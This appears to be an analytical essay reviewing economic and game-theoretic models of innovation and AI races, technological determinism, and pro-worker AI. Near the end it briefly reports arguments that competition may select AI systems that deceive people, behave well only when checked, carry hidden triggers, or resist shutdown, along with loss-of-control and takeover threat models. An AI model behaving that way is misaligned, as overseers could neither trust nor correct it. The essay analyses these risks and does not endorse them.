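A patent or prize that doubles the reward for every invention doesn't help, because it doubles all these numbers. The government would have to pay extra for the better drug, so it would need to know the value of something nobody has made. Bryan and Lemus reach the same conclusion in general. In an earlier abstract of their paper, reprinted by Marginal Revolution (2017), they say that patents and prizes may even be worse than no policy. They also find a bias in the other direction, toward difficult inventions, when firms can keep a larger share of the value.

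Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2021), in *Crises and the Direction of Innovation*, looked for these biases among drug companies at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic and found that too few worked on vaccines. They estimate that a planner concerned only with public benefit would have put 74 percent more firms on vaccines in the first half of 2020. Most of the shortfall arose because a vaccine's maker earns only part of what the vaccine is worth to society. Racing caused the rest, which would have remained even if companies had earned the full value. Their suggested remedies include promising in advance to buy a vaccine at a price that reflects its value, and removing the race by letting companies do research together.

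*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) models a different bias, in which competing firms crowd into the research areas with the highest returns and tackle good problems too soon. In both models, a firm ignores how its choice harms its rivals. Whether this makes firms too timid or too eager depends on which projects they crowd into, so determining the direction of the bias requires evidence.

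### Rushed proteins

Some of the best evidence on racing comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, often by firing X-rays at crystals, and deposit the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used 20,434 of these structures, each the first for its protein, to test whether racing lowers quality. The archive scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. One score, resolution, measures the finest detail the data can show, and researchers can't manipulate it.

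Hill and Stein counted a project as a race if another team was working on the same protein at the same time. They could tell from the archive's dates, which cover even the teams that lost. But scientists rush because they fear a rival, whether or not one exists, so for most of their tests Hill and Stein instead used a protein's "potential". This was the number of citations they predicted for it from facts known beforehand, such as its species and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction was rough, accounting for about 18 percent of the variation in citation rank.

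Scientists raced to solve about 10 percent of the proteins near the top of the range in potential and 6 percent of those near the bottom. They finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, on projects that otherwise took about 1.8 years, but the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. When Hill and Stein compared projects run by the same lead scientist, the quality gap shrank to about half a standard deviation and the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant. There is therefore stronger evidence that racing lowered quality than that it sped up the work.

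Important proteins might be harder to study, which could explain the quality gap. Controlling for protein size reduced the gap by only about a tenth, but size is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Hill and Stein's better test uses structural-genomics groups, publicly funded consortia that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other laboratories, so they have less reason to worry about being first.

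The consortia and the ordinary laboratories did work of similar quality on low-potential proteins. Quality fell as potential rose in both groups, but it fell further in the ordinary laboratories, by an extra 0.4 standard deviations between the bottom and top of the range. The ordinary laboratories also worked faster on high-potential proteins, while the consortia took slightly longer over them. The consortia were more than a year faster on average because they seldom waited to write a paper, so only the change in speed with potential is evidence about racing. The comparison assumes that high-potential proteins are harder to the same degree for both groups, which is plausible but hard to prove. If the consortia cared a little about being first, the comparison understates the effect of racing.

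Experiments have given similar results. Hill and Stein asked scientists in several fields about projects, randomly varying the amount of competition in the descriptions. Scientists who believed a project was very competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. In a laboratory game by Leonid Tiokhin and Maxime Derex (2019), players gathered data before guessing an answer. Those competing with a rival to guess first gathered less data and made more mistakes.

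The damage in structural biology was mostly financial. Later teams usually produced a better structure, but they had to repeat the experiment. Assuming $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that this repetition has cost $2.3–6.6 billion since 1971. The penalty for losing a race was also fairly small. Their companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), found that teams whose rivals published first received 21 percent fewer citations. If a penalty of that size can make careful people rush, competition to win a market or a war could make them rush much more.

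### A race toward disaster

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race in which nobody can repeat a botched experiment. They designed the model for AI but think it also applies to other technologies that give a large advantage to whoever develops them first.

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of caution *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If it succeeds, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*. After a disaster, every team gets 0. Enmity, *e*, is how much the teams mind losing to each other. It ranges from 0, where they don't mind at all, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

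Suppose there are two teams, both know that one is ahead by *D*, and the leader chooses caution *s*. To overtake, the trailing team must lower its own caution to just below *s* − *D*, which is then its chance of success and its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore undercuts the leader when

*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can keep its lead by choosing *s* = *D*/*e*, or full caution if *D*/*e* is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2, the results are as follows.

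| Enmity | Leader's caution | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The trailing team never wins, but its threat to cut corners determines how careless the leader has to be. The percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates, since nobody has measured enmity on this scale. The result depends on the ratio of the leader's lead to its rival's enmity, so the leader can be careful if it is far ahead or if its rival wouldn't much mind losing.

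Armstrong and colleagues then let each team's capability fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, and vary the number of teams and what the teams know. When the maximum is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. The table shows the results of their formulas for a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
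| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. One exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

The race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. The race is usually most dangerous when teams know everyone's capability, though this can be safer than knowing only their own if skill and enmity both matter little.

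Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them, and favouring lines of research in which cutting corners gains little time. But their simplified model assumes that each team sets its level of caution once and can't react to what happens later, and that all teams agree about how dangerous carelessness is. In a real race, the teams that think the danger is small would probably cut the most corners.

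### When rivals spend the safety gains

Safety research may not make a race safer. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe point out in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that rivals can offset the gains by going faster, much as drivers might speed up in a car with better brakes.

A small change to the two-team model above shows how this could work. Suppose researchers halve the risk from any given level of carelessness, so that the chance of disaster is 0.5 × (1 − *s*). The leader is still ahead by 0.2.

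| Enmity | Risk before the discovery | Risk if caution stays the same | Risk after the teams adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

Cutting corners is now less dangerous, so the trailing team is always tempted to do it. The leader has to reduce its caution to 0.2, the level at which even a completely careless rival can't overtake it. The most hostile teams were already at that level, so they keep the whole benefit of the discovery. Teams with an enmity of 0.2 had been fully cautious, and the discovery makes them worse off. This is an extreme result from a crude model, but it suggests that safety research works best when something such as a rule or an agreement stops rivals from using the gains to go faster.

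Other models qualify the original conclusions. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* that the effect of uncertainty on risk depends on the kind of race. The Anh Han and colleagues, in *To regulate or not* (2019), ask when a regulator should step in. In their model, developers need a certain number of steps to dominate a field, and those who follow safety procedures spend more and move more slowly. When only a few steps are needed, developers who skip the procedures win and society is worse off.

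Han and colleagues find that regulation helps only under some conditions. If the danger is small, society gains from getting the technology sooner, and strict rules delay it. In long races, society can benefit from more risk-taking than developers choose by themselves. In the basic version of the model, careless developers bear the harm themselves, which fits a company that might ruin its own product better than a disaster that everyone shares.

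None of these models is based on measurements from a real race between developers, so they are more useful for finding out which conditions matter than for predicting how dangerous a particular race will be.

### Two kinds of race

In the drug example, each company prefers the quick version whatever its rival does, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. A company would switch to the quick drug even if it were sure its rival would stick to the better one, so promises and inspections will not stop it unless someone also punishes it for switching.

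Now suppose the better drug is worth 14 instead of 12. If both companies develop it, each expects 7, which is more than the 6.7 it could get by switching to the quick version. But if one company develops the quick version, the other should too, because it then expects 5 instead of 4.7. This is an assurance game, also known as a trust dilemma or stag hunt, in which each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. The outcome is stable if both companies develop the better drug or if both rush.

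An observer who sees two companies rushing, or two states arming, can't tell from that alone whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma need new incentives, such as fines, but in an assurance game they need a good enough reason to believe each other.

How much trust they need depends on what they stand to gain and lose. Let *R* be what a side gets if both hold back, *T* what it gets by racing alone, *S* what it gets by holding back alone, and *P* what it gets if both race. In an assurance game, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the other side will also hold back is at least

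(*P* − *S*) / ((*P* − *S*) + (*R* − *T*)).

For the drug worth 14, the required trust is 50 percent. It rises if being left behind is terrible, or if racing alone is nearly as good as mutual restraint. If racing alone is better than mutual restraint, no amount of trust is enough, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

Trust is harder to maintain in larger groups. In an experiment, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil (1990) asked players to choose a number from 1 to 7 in repeated rounds. Everyone earned the most if all of them chose 7, but a player who chose a high number earned less if anybody else chose a low one. In groups of 14 to 16, somebody soon chose 1 and most of the others followed. Nearly all the pairs who kept playing together settled on 7. The stakes were only a few dollars, but a shared interest in a good outcome is clearly not enough to secure it in an assurance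 game with many players.

### Deciding when to stop

The same race can begin as a prisoner's dilemma and later become an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each improve a technology until they decide to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Development also risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk depends only on the leading firm's progress. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has built.

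Suppose a year of progress raises a firm's own profits by 8 percent and lowers its rival's by 6 percent. The annual risk of disaster begins at zero and rises by one percentage point a year. For the first eight years, each firm does better by continuing, whatever the other does. After that, the risk outweighs the extra profit, and each firm would like to stop if its rival stops too.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, Fudenberg and Koh's results imply that both stop after eight years. A firm that stops then can count on its rival to follow, since the rival would gain nothing by going on alone, so the race doesn't continue forever. By then, the chance that a disaster has already happened is about 27 percent. If the two firms had to move together, a year of progress would raise profits by only 2 percent, because each firm's gain comes largely at the other's expense. They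 would stop after two years, with a 2 percent chance of disaster. When they can move separately, racing stays profitable for each of them for another six years.

Delays make this worse. If news that a rival has stopped travels very slowly, a firm that stops gets nothing in return for a long time, so both firms may keep going until disaster strikes. If the news travels quickly, both eventually stop, but a little too late, because each would like to stop second.

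Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that each suspect the other would never stop. When trust is low, the firms always race to disaster. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop immediately or race forever, and better monitoring can at first do harm. A firm that can detect a halt quickly loses little by waiting for its rival to stop first, so both may wait and keep racing.

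Armstrong and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous when teams learn how capable their rivals are, because they can then judge whether a gamble might succeed. In a later model, Fudenberg and Koh find that learning whether a rival has stopped mostly makes a race safer, because firms then know whether restraint will be returned. Ideally, then, inspectors could confirm a halt without revealing how far each side had got.

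The model's assumption that stopping is final is generous, since most real companies and governments could start again. A rival who sees a halted project can't be sure it will stay halted.

### Races against imaginary rivals

Beliefs about a rival can start a race even if they are wrong. The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Germany would build a bomb, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that it might. The American project grew to employ more than 100,000 people.

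The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, because Germany had excellent physicists and access to uranium. But in early 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the German work remained a fairly small research effort. The Allies didn't know this. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

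A mistaken belief about the German threat started the race. If that threat was the only reason for it, the race should have ended when the belief was corrected. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos around that time because he thought the reason for the project had gone, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then the United States had other reasons to finish, including the war with Japan, its future relations with the Soviet Union, and the money it had already spent.

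The "missile gap" followed a similar course. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence predicted that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, a new estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, and the true number was lower still. The United States was well ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own force and caught up by the end of the decade.

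Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had encouraged the mistake by boasting about his missiles. He could hardly allow inspections, because they would have shown how weak he was. This is a general difficulty for assurance games, because the side that is behind may have the most to gain from mutual restraint but also has the strongest reason to hide its position.

In Armstrong's two-team model, a leader that underestimates its lead takes more risk than it needs to win. With an enmity of 1, a team that is ahead by 0.8 needs to accept only a 20 percent risk of disaster, but it accepts 80 percent if it believes it is ahead by only 0.2. A leader that overestimates its lead loses the race, so a government that mainly fears losing will tend to assume that its rival is close. The American "window of vulnerability" in the 1970s and the Soviet biological weapons programme were both based partly on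 such assumptions.

### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a congressional commission recommended trying to develop highly capable AI before China through a programme like the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the usual reasons for such a race are also reasons not to run it. The case for racing assumes that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all intellectual tasks, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. It also assumes that governments understand this and want above all to survive. They grant both assumptions for the sake of argument.

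They then describe three dangers that a country would have to get past in order to win:

- **War.** If one country is about to gain the power to cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrents, they have a strong reason to attack its data centres first. If they can steal its work instead, they don't need to attack, but then it gains no lead.
- **Loss of control.** An AI able to defeat the world's strongest armies would be a mortal danger to its own makers if they lost control of it. A decisive advantage also requires very sudden progress, which would leave them little time to develop controls.
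- **Concentrated power.** Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American victory could end American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country would prefer mutual restraint to winning, which makes the race an assurance game. On their account, even a purely selfish government should hold back if it expects its rival to. Their argument doesn't depend on the concern for humanity as a whole that the physicist Arthur Compton showed when he said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending human life with the first atomic test.

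In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A side that races alone gets 2, and the side left behind gets 0. By the formula above, holding back is the better choice if there is at least an 11 percent chance that the other side will do the same, so they think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. But that threshold depends heavily on the two numbers that a supporter of racing would dispute.

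| Value of racing alone | Value of being left behind | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 11% |
| 9 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −20 | 72% |
| 9 | −20 | 95% |
| More than 10 | 0 or −20 | No amount is enough |

A government that is confident it can control superintelligence will put a high value on racing while its rival holds back, and one that fears conquest will put a very low value on being left behind. Katzke and Futerman cannot easily dismiss the fear of conquest, because they have granted that superintelligence is decisive. They also give an example in which racing is rational. If American leaders think there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own system, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't, they will build it. To hold back, they would need an agreement that reduced the Chinese risk to below 10 percent.

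Supporters of racing also say that a large lead would give the leader time for safety. In Armstrong's model, a bigger *D* does allow the leader to be more careful. Katzke and Futerman answer that a rival is most likely to attack when it sees itself falling far behind, so the race stays peaceful only while it is close, and a close race leaves no extra time for safety. They cite a war game about such a race in which the players who fell behind regularly attacked. That is weak evidence, because players don't suffer the consequences of a war they start. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) further argues that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If so, a government can't treat its rival's plans as fixed when it decides whether to race.

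Verification is another weak point. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often reveal other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept that this rules out controlling AI in general, because its civilian and military uses are nearly impossible to tell apart. They think a superintelligence project would be easier to control because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and no economy would yet depend on it.

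Inspections work if superintelligence comes from a separate project with its own buildings. If companies reach it by gradually improving the systems they sell, using the same chips and staff, inspectors would have to examine ordinary commercial AI and the company secrets involved. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that inspections would also become harder if developers could spread the work across many sites or use much less computing power.

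The argument also depends on there being few contestants. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries aiming to build AI with general abilities, and warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. Most of those programmes had far fewer resources than a great power, so the number of serious contestants is probably much smaller. But even if there were only ten, and each independently had a 95 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would hold back is only about 60 percent.

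Treating a country as one player is also a problem. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power as a danger, and for most citizens it would be. But it might be the main attraction for the few people who ended up in control, as glory was for the kings in Hoffman's model. A leader in that position could prefer winning to mutual restraint even if nearly everyone else in the country preferred restraint.

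Better verification can answer some of these replies, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. But agreeing on the danger would not be enough, because a government that sees an assurance game will still race if it suspects that its rival sees a prisoner's dilemma.

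## Whether the form of AI is already fixed

A government deciding whether to race assumes that its decision matters. Barnett and colleagues think such decisions have little effect on what people eventually build. In their October 2025 essay they compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in the way, but the water still reaches the bottom. Their argument has four steps:

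1. **Discovery.** People find a technology soon after its prerequisites exist, and there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
2. **No refusal.** Societies can delay a technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, but they can't forgo it.
3. **Full automation.** AI that replaces human workers entirely offers such an advantage, and tools that only assist workers can't match it.
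4. **Conclusion.** Somebody will therefore automate virtually every job, and the only choice left is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it.

Barnett and his co-authors founded Mechanize, a company that sells training environments for AI agents and aims to automate the whole economy. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Luke Drago, one of their critics, co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building AI to work for individual people. Each side would profit from being believed, which is a good reason to check their reasoning but doesn't show who is right.

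### What the prerequisites settle

Barnett and colleagues support the discovery claim with cases of independent invention, as Heilbroner did, and add an example from AI. They estimate from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours why such gaps might be short. Researchers knew how to train neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make the method useful. If they had missed the idea, computing would have kept getting cheaper until any doctoral student could experiment, and somebody would probably have found it. So a breakthrough can't come much before the computing power it needs is available, and it is unlikely to come much later.

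This is a good argument about pace, but it does not settle what form AI will take. The same language model can help a paralegal draft letters or draft them on its own, and training it takes the same computing power either way.

Drago replies that particular decisions brought general AI decades closer. In 2017 Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, when it could have kept the design secret. OpenAI began as a non-profit with pledges of $1 billion from donors who expected no return. It released ChatGPT in 2022 even though, according to Drago, most people at the company didn't expect it to succeed.

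"Decades" is probably too long, at least for ChatGPT. Google had announced a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021, so somebody else might have started the boom within a few years. Barnett and colleagues also concede that timing is open, so examples about timing don't refute their argument. Societies that had the same prerequisites but chose different designs are better evidence against it. Drago cites the Mesoamericans, who knew the wheel but built no carts.

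Barnett and colleagues can reply that they only claim humanity will develop "roughly" the same technologies in roughly the same way. But we can't infer from so loose a claim whether AI will assist workers or replace them, so the case for full automation has to rest on the claims about advantage.

### Which advantages are decisive

Drago objects that the argument narrows. It starts with the claim that technologies in general emerge almost spontaneously once they are possible, but in discussing nuclear power it covers only technologies that give a decisive advantage. He thinks this makes the argument unfalsifiable, because if people do without a technology, a determinist can always say that it wasn't decisive.

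Limiting the claim to decisive technologies isn't a fault in itself, because the claim can still be tested if someone says in advance which technologies are decisive. Barnett and colleagues do this for AI, predicting that any nation that doesn't adopt it will quickly fall far behind. How far depends on how much growth AI produces. The table compares a country that adopts AI with one that doesn't and grows by 2 percent a year, assuming both start equally rich.

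| Adopter's growth per year | Adopter's relative income after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 2.1 times | 4.5 times |
| 30% | 11 times | 128 times |

If neighbours that adopted AI grew by 3 percent a year, a country could refuse AI for a generation without losing much, but if they grew by 30 percent, they could dominate it within a decade or so. No large economy has ever sustained 30 percent growth, so the prediction depends on AI doing something unprecedented. AI might do this, but we can't infer from past technologies that it will.

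The argument also has a gap, because the prediction compares countries that use AI with countries that don't, while the conclusion is about full automation. To support the conclusion, Barnett and colleagues need to compare a fully automated country with one whose people work with very good AI tools. If AI did 90 percent of the work in every job there, almost instantly, and people did the other 10 percent as before, output per person could rise tenfold, making that country far richer than any today.

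Barnett and colleagues could reply that a rival that automates 99 percent of the work could raise its output a hundredfold, and that full automation would remove any such limit. A country that had become ten times richer would still have reason to fear an enemy that had become a hundred times richer. This reply is strong for states that expect to fight each other, but much weaker for a country with friendly neighbours, which could stay at 90 percent automation and live very well.

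### Whether the ability to refuse can grow

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, offers a different argument against the no-refusal claim. He accepts that humanity coordinates badly now, but argues that it can improve, and that a civilisation able to act intentionally could choose among the technologies open to it.

This has some historical support. In 1900 no international body inspected weapons plants, but the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, now inspects nuclear sites around the world. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries have almost eliminated the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. These chemicals had affordable substitutes, however, so Barnett and colleagues could cite the ozone case as evidence for their own view.

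AI might make coordination easier. Dafoe suggests that two rivals could each send an AI negotiator into a sealed session that reveals only a proposed deal, so neither side would have to give away secrets to bargain. He also mentions the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for people who disagree about a political question. Researchers at Google DeepMind, where Dafoe works, reported that it found common ground better than the human mediators they employed.

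But Dafoe doesn't assume that more capable AI systems will cooperate well. Their goals may be stranger than those of any human negotiator, and neither side is likely to let the other examine its system's inner workings. A system could contain a hidden trigger that reverses its behaviour.

The best reply to Kulveit is that coordination has to improve before full automation arrives, and whoever is winning the AI race has little reason to help. The International Atomic Energy Agency did not open until twelve years after Hiroshima, when three countries already had the bomb. Kulveit himself describes a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who try to make human labour unnecessary.

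### Different routes to the same place

*Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technodeterminist, argues that even when an end result is inevitable, how it comes about still matters. Britain was bound to lose its empire because it was too small to keep paying for one. The United States left early, after a war, while Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully. India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. People living through these events would hardly have called the outcomes the same, even though all four countries became independent.

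Small events can matter even more. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. Both countries had held nuclear weapons for more than thirty years, but that didn't determine whether they would use them that night.

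Barnett and colleagues can fairly object that these examples are about the consequences of a technology or of an empire's end, while their claim is about which technologies people build. But their advice to hasten automation is also about consequences. If full automation is coming regardless, an engineer who joins Mechanize can only change when it arrives, so the advice depends entirely on whether sooner is better.

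They give this question only a short passage near the end, where they promise material abundance and much longer lives. If AI would cure diseases that kill a million people a year, five million people would die of them during a five-year delay. *Water Above the Ocean* takes such losses seriously, and favours getting self-driving cars to people quickly. But moving quickly also leaves less time to prepare for dangers such as engineered plagues.

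Drago quotes Barnett's own earlier estimate that human wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize answers that people could live on investments, government payments and charity. That may be possible, but many people own no investments, and governments would need time to arrange the payments.

### The case for AI that assists workers

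In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that AI could take a different form. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They distinguish five types of technology, which the table illustrates mostly with examples from electrical work.

| Type | Example | Effect on the value of workers' expertise |
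|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall |
| Automating | A robot that installs cables | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | A blood oximeter | Newcomers gain, experts may lose |
| New task-creating | Fibre-optic networks | Rises |

A better cable stripper may or may not help electricians, because it lets them get more done, which can lower the price of their work. Only technologies that create new tasks count as unambiguously pro-worker. Such tasks have been important in the past. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers were in specialties that did not exist in 1940.

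Acemoglu and colleagues think AI is better suited to collaboration than to automation. A machine that works alone has to be right nearly all the time, which is why nobody would accept a spreadsheet that invented numbers. But a tool that advises an expert can be useful even if it is often wrong, because the expert can overrule it.

One of their examples comes from a Chinese delivery platform. Its couriers had to phone customers to get into buildings, so hearing-impaired couriers completed fewer orders and got worse reviews. In 2024 the platform added a chatbot that converted between text and speech. The gap in reviews closed, and the hearing-impaired couriers, who tended to work longer hours, then outperformed the others.

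Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why the market might not provide enough tools like this, even if they are useful. One is that managers can profit from automation that makes society poorer. Suppose a company's workers produce goods worth 100 and earn 60, although they could earn only 40 elsewhere. A machine would produce 90 at a cost of 45. Replacing the workers raises the company's profit from 40 to 45, but the workers lose 20, so the company and the workers together are worse off by 15.

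Developers have their own reasons to favour automation. The leading AI companies already know how to sell automation software to businesses. Many of their researchers also see artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the field's highest goal, and OpenAI defines AGI by its ability to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) adds that economists rarely look at how benchmarks, leaderboards and publication norms steer AI research. It proposes measuring how much people and AI achieve together.

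However, the evidence that the market fails is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that there are no authoritative estimates of how much AI work goes into automation, and they rely on anecdotes and their own informal assessment.

In *wtf is pro worker ai*, the economist Joshua Gans finds a tension in their definition. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people a skill tends to lower what the skill earns. He points out that education isn't clearly pro-worker by this standard either. Literate people lost their advantage when everyone else learned to read, but hardly anyone thinks universal schooling was bad for workers.

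Gans also doubts that anyone can tell in advance which technologies will help, and Acemoglu and colleagues' examples support him. They consider Empowerment Companion, an app that guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results, potentially pro-worker. They don't take that view of Amazon's Flex app, which assigns work to delivery drivers, monitors them and can dismiss them. Yet they guess that the two apps are technologically similar and differ mainly in the employer's intentions. If so, the difference lies in how the apps are used, and a government that subsidised the design could end up paying for surveillance.

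But a government can stop favouring machines without predicting which tools will help workers. In 2020 Acemoglu and two other colleagues estimated that American taxes took 25 to 33 percent of the return to labour, but only about 5 percent of the return to equipment and software. Evening out those rates would remove a subsidy for replacing people, whatever form AI then took.

### Competing with a cheaper substitute

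Barnett and colleagues agree that AI will mostly assist people in the short run, but they doubt that this can last. In their example, someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

The example assumes that the robots are cheap and do the job well. Suppose a technician costs $40 an hour and an assistive tool adds $2 an hour. Together they finish two jobs an hour, so each job costs $21. A fully automatic system does the same job for $3 but makes more mistakes. Keeping the technician is worth the extra $18 per job only if it prevents at least that much damage on average.

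| Extra mistakes by the automatic system | Keeping the technician pays if a mistake costs |
|---|---|
| 5 in 100 jobs | more than $360 |
| 2 in 100 | more than $900 |
| 1 in 200 | more than $3,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | more than $18,000 |

Tools that assist workers therefore last longest where mistakes are expensive, as in aircraft repair, and lose their advantage as automatic systems become more reliable. If the automatic system makes no extra mistakes, the technician can still compete, but only at $3 a job. At two jobs an hour, she would earn $6, or $4 after paying for the tool, which isn't enough to live on. A tool that let her do twenty jobs an hour would leave her $58, but it would be doing nearly all the work.

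In 2005, two amateurs using three computers won an online chess tournament against teams that included grandmasters with computers of their own. Chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner rarely adds anything.

Drago thinks automation will create a market for tools that keep people employed. Individuals far outnumber large companies, so makers of these tools would have more customers to learn from and could improve them faster. He hopes the tools' costs will fall as those of solar panels did. But solar panels produce the same electricity as a coal plant, so buyers needed only a lower price to switch. A company buying legal work has no particular reason to care whether a lawyer keeps her job.

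Drago also warns that people who have lost their wages can't buy the tools, so he wants developers to start while most people still have money to spend. When he wrote in 2025, he could also say that autonomous agents performed poorly and assistants were more useful. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so his side has less time.

Acemoglu and colleagues concede that companies expecting AGI within a few years may see little point in tools for workers, but they doubt that AGI is near. Their disagreement with Barnett and colleagues is therefore largely about how soon machines will become reliable enough to work alone. Neither side has shown that assistants could compete successfully with such machines in an open market.

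A law can keep people in a job even then. Autopilots can fly an airliner for most of a journey, but regulators still require two pilots on large passenger jets. Every airline bears the cost, so none loses business to a rival with fewer pilots. These rules are easiest to keep for work that must be done locally, such as nursing or teaching. If a country imposed one on its software industry, the industry might move to another country.

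### Competition among organisations run by AI

Dafoe's theory is about competition among groups of people. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies Darwinian reasoning to AI systems themselves. Natural selection requires that versions vary, that new versions inherit traits from old ones, and that some traits help versions spread more than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions.

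Hendrycks expects competition among companies and armies to do much of the selecting among AI systems. A company moves faster if its AI can act without a manager's approval, so companies have a reason to hand over more and more decisions. He fears that the most successful systems will be good at gaining influence, deceiving people and resisting shutdown.

Selection could also happen much faster among AI systems than it did among societies. An arrangement with a 10 percent yearly advantage took about 96 years to become nearly universal. If companies replaced their AI systems every month, and a new type had a 10 percent advantage at each replacement, the same change would take about eight years.

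People can select AI systems only for traits they can observe, which weakens one objection to Hendrycks. The objection is that people choose which systems to copy, much as breeders made dogs friendlier and easier to train than wolves, and customers presumably want AI that does as it is told. Volkswagen, however, sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that reduced emissions fully only during official tests. Similarly, an AI system that behaved well only when somebody was checking could be just as popular as an honest one.

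It is also unclear how much AI systems will vary. If most companies use copies of a handful of models, the intentions and mistakes of a few developers may matter more than selection among millions of systems. Those developers would then have more control than Hendrycks's argument suggests, though not necessarily enough to determine what form AI takes.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose power even if no AI system rebels or is selfish. Economies and states serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Replacing people with AI in these roles may be sensible for each organisation that does it, but every replacement reduces people's bargaining power, and the losses reinforce each other. For instance, companies that no longer need workers can use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them.

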